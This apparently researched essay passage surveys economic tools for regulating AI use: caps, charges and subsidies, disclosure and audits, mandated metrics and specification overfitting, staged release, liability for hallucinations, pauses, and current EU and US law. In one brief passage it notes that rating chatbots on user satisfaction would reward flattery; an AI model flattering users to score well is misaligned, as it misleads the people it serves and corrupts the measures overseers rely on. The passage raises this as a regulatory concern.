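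Limits and signs help when people disagree about the size of an effect, but only if they agree on what would count as a benefit. People disagree about whether the political shift among users of X's feed is a benefit, so limits and signs cannot help there.

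## What can regulators change?

A regulator can change the metric a firm optimises, the price the firm pays for using AI, or the amount of use the law permits. It can rarely hand work back to people, as a council can when its AI handles renewals worse than its officials do, because somebody else builds the system and decides how to use it.

The hospital in the earlier example sends q hundred cases a day to an AI tool. Each case costs the hospital $2 and does $3 of harm to other people. The regulator believes one more case is worth 12 − q dollars to the hospital, so it wants 700 cases a day. It can charge the hospital $3 a case or cap use at 700 cases a day. But the hospital knows the tool better than the regulator, and the true benefit might be higher or lower than the regulator believes.

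| | Benefit is 12 − q | Benefit is 14 − q | Benefit is 10 − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient level | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| No regulation | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Charge of $3 a case | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Cap of 700 cases | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The charge works in every column because the hospital weighs it against what the hospital knows about the benefit. The cap causes underuse when the tool is better than the regulator thought, and leaves some overuse when it is worse. The charge's weakness is that the regulator must know the harm per case.

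Neither a cap nor a charge helps if the hospital uses the tool too little. Suppose each case brings outsiders $2 of uncounted benefit instead of harm. A cap can't raise the number of cases and a charge lowers it, but a subsidy of $2 a case would raise it from 1,000 to the efficient 1,200. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the hospital uses the tool too much or too little before it picks an instrument.

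### What disclosure achieves

Regulating the metric looks attractive because the problem starts there. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator overseeing firms that use algorithms to select people, for example for jobs or loans. Some firms discriminate against a disadvantaged group.

Society's objective in the model is to maximise

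Σ ψ × θ × t

over all applicants, with a fixed number of places. Here θ is the applicant's expected outcome, such as output at work, t is the chance that the applicant gets a place, and ψ is the weight society puts on the applicant's group. The firm maximises the same sum with its own weights, λ, in place of ψ. A discriminating firm gives the disadvantaged group a lower λ than everyone else.

An algorithm of this kind has two parts, a predictor that estimates θ and a decision rule that turns the estimates into offers. Rambachan and colleagues first ask what a social planner would do if it built the algorithm itself. A planner that wanted to favour the disadvantaged group would lower that group's threshold in the decision rule and leave the predictor unchanged. The planner would give the predictor all the available data, including group membership and records that past discrimination has distorted,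 as long as they helped predict the outcome. This fits what Autor and colleagues found with X-rays.

Regulating someone else's algorithm is harder. Suppose a firm values disadvantaged workers' output at 80 per cent of its true worth, and the law forbids it to consider group membership. Applicant A would produce $100 an hour and lives in a district where 75 per cent of applicants are disadvantaged. Applicant B would produce $90 an hour and lives in a district where 25 per cent are. The firm uses each applicant's district to estimate the chance that they are disadvantaged. It values A at 100 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8) = $85 and B at 90 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = $85.50, so it hires B.

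A regulator who sees only that the firm considers the district can't tell whether the firm uses it to predict output or to screen people out. Banning its use makes honest firms' predictions somewhat less accurate, but permitting it lets dishonest firms discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off, and in their model some discrimination always remains when people make the decisions.

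Full disclosure removes the trade-off. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can work out which characteristics predict the outcome, then permit those and ban the others, along with group membership. Discriminating firms then have to make the same choices as fair ones, so discrimination in the model falls to zero without any loss of useful information. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off than it was with human decision-makers.

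The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Rambachan and colleagues state, that everybody agrees on which outcome to predict. They cite care management software that predicted cost instead of health as a case where people disagreed. Disclosure would have revealed that choice of target, much as Twitter's published code revealed the weight on replies, but a regulator can't use the model to decide what the target should be. The model is therefore most useful for hiring or lending, where a regulator may share the firm's definition of a good result, and least useful for feeds, where that definition is disputed.

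Even with full disclosure, a regulator may also be unable to understand a complex model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, assume that an audit yields only a simplified description of such a model. A regulator could require models simple enough to understand completely, but that makes them less accurate. They find that allowing complex models and auditing them afterwards is better if the distortion a self-interested firm would introduce is small compared with the uncertainty about future conditions.

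Blattner and colleagues show that an audit should examine the part of the model the firm has a motive to distort, such as a lender's estimates for its riskiest customers. Most tools for explaining AI models instead describe what drives the average prediction. If the firm has only one motive to distort the model and the audit can extract one piece of information about it, the audit can achieve the best possible outcome. An audit of a feed would measure how a political post's rank changes as the post becomes more hostile, which a list of the most influential inputs might not reveal.

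They also warn against judging firms purely by results. A lender with a sound model may suffer many defaults because of a recession. If the regulator punishes defaults regardless of their cause, even a well-intentioned lender will refuse all risky applicants to protect itself, and the market will go from providing too much credit to providing too little.

### When the law's metric becomes the target

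A regulator can also set a metric. Laws usually state broad requirements, such as fairness or robustness, which somebody has to turn into numbers. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, explain how this works under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission asks standards organisations to write detailed technical standards. A system that meets a standard listed in the EU's official journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act unless somebody shows otherwise.

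This procedure assumes that a metric can capture each requirement, and that changing a system to meet the metric won't make it worse in other ways. Roth and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They define *specification overfitting* as optimising a system so heavily for a specified metric that it does worse on the broader requirement or on the task itself. For example, a lender could equalise approval rates between two groups by rejecting good applicants from one of them.

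One review covered 74 research papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured an extra requirement of this kind. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the metric, but only 48 studied how this affected other metrics. Just one paper recommended a concrete way to use the metric during development that improves the system overall. The review shows how little guidance developers had, though it doesn't measure how often overfitting happens.

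Better evidence on how firms respond to a legal metric comes from car safety. In 1994 the United States introduced a side-impact test that used a single crash-test dummy, modelled on an average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. Jane Wu's *Measurement for Dummies?* (2025) examined which passengers benefited. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*, Wu analysed more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007. The risk of death fell by about 72 per cent for people of the dummy's size and by about 41 per cent for everyone else.

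The difference came from the manufacturers. Wu checked whether each firm had a record of fixing safety problems before the government ordered a recall, and whether its patents drew on research into measurement and testing. Firms with both traits cut deaths by about 54 per cent across all body sizes. Firms with neither cut deaths by about 63 per cent among people who matched the dummy, but made no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. Firms without a testing culture also tended to add steel and padding, which made their cars about 39 pounds heavier.

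Mandated metrics can work. This one was narrow, and some firms designed to it and did no more, but it still saved many lives, including those of people very unlike the dummy. However, the benefits were spread much less evenly than the law intended, and they depended on motives and skills that the law did not control.

Regulators can reduce the problem by revising the metric. After IIHS, the insurers' research institute, began testing back-seat protection, the Hyundai Sonata received the lowest possible rating in 2023, although it protected its driver well. NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* reports that Hyundai then improved the rear seat belts, and the 2025 model earned the highest rating. Hyundai was still designing for the test, which now covered more of what people care about.

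However, a more accurate metric isn't always a better one to publish. American crash ratings assume that the two vehicles weigh the same, but a heavier car protects its occupants better, partly at the expense of the people in the other vehicle. Ratings that took weight into account would describe the buyer's own risk more accurately, but would leave out the harm to the other driver. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimate that such ratings would push manufacturers towards heavier cars, with a response of 7 pounds per 100 pounds of a representative vehicle's weight.

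Regulators will face the same choice with AI. Rating chatbots on user satisfaction would measure something real, but it would also reward flattery. Regulators would do better to use several measures and keep some of the tests hidden, as SpecBench does. Any fixed metric can worsen overuse and underuse at once by encouraging too much of what it counts and too little of everything else.

### Why taxing the harm may fail

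Economists usually prefer to leave the metric alone and charge firms for the harm they cause, which is called a *Pigouvian tax*. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to fix the source, including its own metric. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines when this approach fails.

In their model, one developer sells an algorithm to N households over two periods. Let u be the value to a user, i the expected harm to that user, and e the expected harm that each additional user does to every household. The developer may suffer some of the external harm too, so let χ be its exposure, either 0 or 1. Releasing the algorithm is good for society if

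u − i ≥ (N + χ)e,

but an unregulated developer releases it if u − i ≥ χe. With millions of households, the developer ignores almost all of the external harm. If users also overlook the harm to themselves, they will pay the full u, and i drops out of the developer's calculation as well. The developer then has even less reason to hold back.

Nobody knows i or e at the start. The developer can learn about them by first releasing the algorithm to a limited group in a *beta test*.

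An invented example shows why both a trial and an approval are necessary. Suppose a tool has a million potential users, each willing to pay $100 a year for it. Each user would do either $20 or $300 of harm a year to other people, and the regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it's $300. The expected harm is $132 per user, so releasing the tool to everyone would cost society an expected $32 million a year. A one-year trial with 10,000 users would reveal the true harm.

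| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −$32m | −$32m | −$64m |
| One decision on today's evidence (refuse) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compulsory trial, then the developer decides | −$0.3m | −$32m | −$32.3m |
| Trial, then approval or withdrawal | −$0.3m | +$48m | +$47.7m |

Approval alone keeps out a tool that is more likely than not to be valuable. Testing alone shows whether the tool is valuable, but a developer that bears none of the harm releases it whatever the result. The last policy is worthwhile because the regulator can act on the result. There is a 60 per cent chance that the tool gains society $80 million a year, and the regulator withdraws it if it does not.

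A tax equal to the actual harm would do just as well if the developer shared the regulator's beliefs. The developer would expect to pay $132 in tax and earn $100 per user, so it would run the trial first and then sell the tool only if the harm turned out to be $20. But developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that sees only a 5 per cent chance of serious harm expects to pay $34 per user, so it releases the tool to everybody at once. It withdraws the tool after a year if the harm proves serious, but society's expected gain still falls from $47.7 million to $16 million.

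Limited liability weakens the tax even when everyone agrees about the risk. If the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue of $100 per user, the developer expects to pay 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = $52 per user. It again releases the tool to everyone, because it doesn't pay for damage beyond its revenue.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right advance tax has to offset the developer's optimism, including its overestimate of how often a trial will lead to a profitable release. But the regulator can't observe that optimism, and a developer who expected to pay more tax for being optimistic would pretend to be pessimistic. If liability is capped, an advance tax can still lead the developer to make the right decision about release after the trial, but not to choose the right size of trial.

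Their May 2026 version proposes a two-stage policy. If the risk is small, the regulator lets the developer release the algorithm immediately. If the risk is large, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then permits full release or orders withdrawal based on what everyone has learned. In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It still works when liability is limited.

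The policy has precedents. Britain's financial regulator introduced trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Anthropic limited the initial release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which Guerreiro and colleagues regard as a voluntary version of the policy.

"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer in the example is right about the 5 per cent, each user brings society an expected $66 a year. The two-stage policy would then have caused underuse, because holding back 990,000 users for a year costs society about $65 million. The model assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society.

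Trials also have to reveal the harm, which is plausible for a diagnostic tool but less so for a feed, where a small trial hardly changes what other people post. In the model, an algorithm's harm may be certain to appear only when the whole population uses it. The regulator may then learn little from a small trial, and could be falsely reassured by it.

### Who pays when an AI gets it wrong?

Court-awarded damages work something like a tax on actual harm. But professionals often use AI in their work, so the law has to decide whether the professional or the AI's developer pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who consults an AI before choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The AI sometimes *hallucinates*, meaning it gives a plausible answer with no sound basis. The expert can pay to check the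 answer, and the developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert can't see how much the developer has invested.

If the expert is liable, they have the right incentives to check and choose carefully, but the developer has no reason to invest. If the developer is liable instead, it invests, but the expert becomes careless. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability is better only when it leads to checking that matters.

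Suppose an undetected hallucination does $50,000 of harm, and a $200 check catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. A check prevents an average of $800 of harm if 20 answers in 1,000 are hallucinations, but only $80 if 2 in 1,000 are, and it breaks even at 5 in 1,000. Below that rate, society loses nothing when experts stop checking, so the developer should be liable. The best liability rule may therefore change as AI improves.

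They also find that developer liability can reduce the use of AI, even though it lets the expert shift the blame. An expert who cares about his reputation may avoid the AI because he foresees that he won't bother to check. A more accurate AI can also do harm if it tempts experts to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. A possible compromise is to make the developer liable only if the expert did check, but courts would then have to establish whether he did.

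There is little reason to make the operator liable when a product works without supervision. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't check its steering, and Waymo both builds and runs its cars, so it has nobody to pass the liability to. Liability is harder to assign for privately owned products, because the manufacturer decides how much control the owner keeps. De Chiara and colleagues cite work by Chen and Hua in which the firm chooses this degree of autonomy together with its spending on safety. If owners were liable for whatever happened while they were in control, a manufacturer might hand control back at the most dangerous moments.

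Liability can also make adopters too cautious. A hospital that pays for an AI's errors, but not for injuries the AI could have prevented, may reject a useful tool. Liability also deters little if the firm can't pay the damages. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, and they expect a market in which insurers underwrite what AI agents do. Compulsory insurance would in principle cover damages that a firm can't pay. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies, which suggests that insurers find these risks hard to price too.

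### Should adoption slow down or speed up?

A temporary halt is the bluntest way to control how much AI is used. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economists disagree about delay, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether a technology is harmful.

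Guerreiro and colleagues summarise two of these analyses. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that information about the risk of disaster arrives with time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. This favours waiting. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about the harm by using the technology, so each early use has the extra benefit of providing information. That can justify faster adoption, as long as society can reverse it.

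In the example with a million users, if outside research would reveal the tool's harm within a year anyway, a complete pause has an expected value of $48 million, slightly more than the trial. If only use can reveal the harm, the pause gains nothing, because no one knows more at the end of it than at the start.

Reversibility matters at least as much. Suppose the trial had a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent harm, perhaps because criminals copied the model and nobody could recall it. The trial would stop being worthwhile once that harm exceeded about $4.8 billion. Most supporters of a pause worry about much larger disasters, so they can accept Gans's reasoning and still reject his conclusion for the most powerful systems. The reasoning is much more persuasive for a feed or a mammogram-reading system, because its operator can switch it off.

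A pause in training also differs from a pause in use. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left existing systems in use, so people would have kept learning about their effects, but not about the next generation's faults. Supporters also wanted time for safety research, some of which doesn't depend on releasing anything.

A pause treats all uses alike, so it prevents overuse but also causes underuse. The more good uses it blocks, the more underuse it causes. A uniform tax has the same effects. In Pinter's two-sector economy, for example, a charge on AI capacity helped in software but did harm in devices.

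### What current law reaches

European law has come closest to addressing the use of engagement as an objective. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Act. The Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram and called on their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc,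 2026, *EU*).

Removing infinite scroll and autoplay would change how platforms deliver posts, but their ranking formulas could still reward the same predicted replies and viewing time. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) also lists notifications and personalised recommendation algorithms among the features the Commission criticised. Changing those algorithms could change what the formulas reward. It could also cause underuse of personalisation if platforms responded by switching it off altogether, since the Twitter audit suggests that users mainly dislike its effect on political posts.

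The size of a DSA fine is unrelated to the harm. The maximum is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. A fine that large can force a company to obey a rule, but unlike a Pigouvian tax, it gives the company no reason to look for harms that the rule doesn't mention.

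The EU's AI Act mostly leaves the choice of objective to the developer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, once these rules take effect under the Act's phased timetable. Accuracy is judged against the system's objective, so a model that predicted patients' costs very accurately could meet the requirement while directing help to the wrong people. The Act's separate duty to manage risks might cover such a case.

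One provision, Article 5, does mention objectives. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This covers extreme cases, but ranking posts by predicted clicks would not normally count as deception, even if users later regretted clicking.

The EU has also widened liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not wasted time or a more hostile election campaign. The EU withdrew a broader AI Liability Directive that would have made some other claims easier to prove.

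The United States relies more on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post, but some courts have begun to treat a platform's ranking or design as the company's own work. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old had died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended in a video. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block the claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot after a 14-year-old user's suicide.

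Both rulings decided only whether a case could go ahead, not whether the company was to blame. They matter because a plaintiff who can sue over a product's design can demand the company's internal documents, which may record what it optimised for and what its tests showed. A court still needs an identifiable victim and proof of what caused the harm, so lawsuits will tend to address severe harm to a few people long before they address small harms spread over millions.
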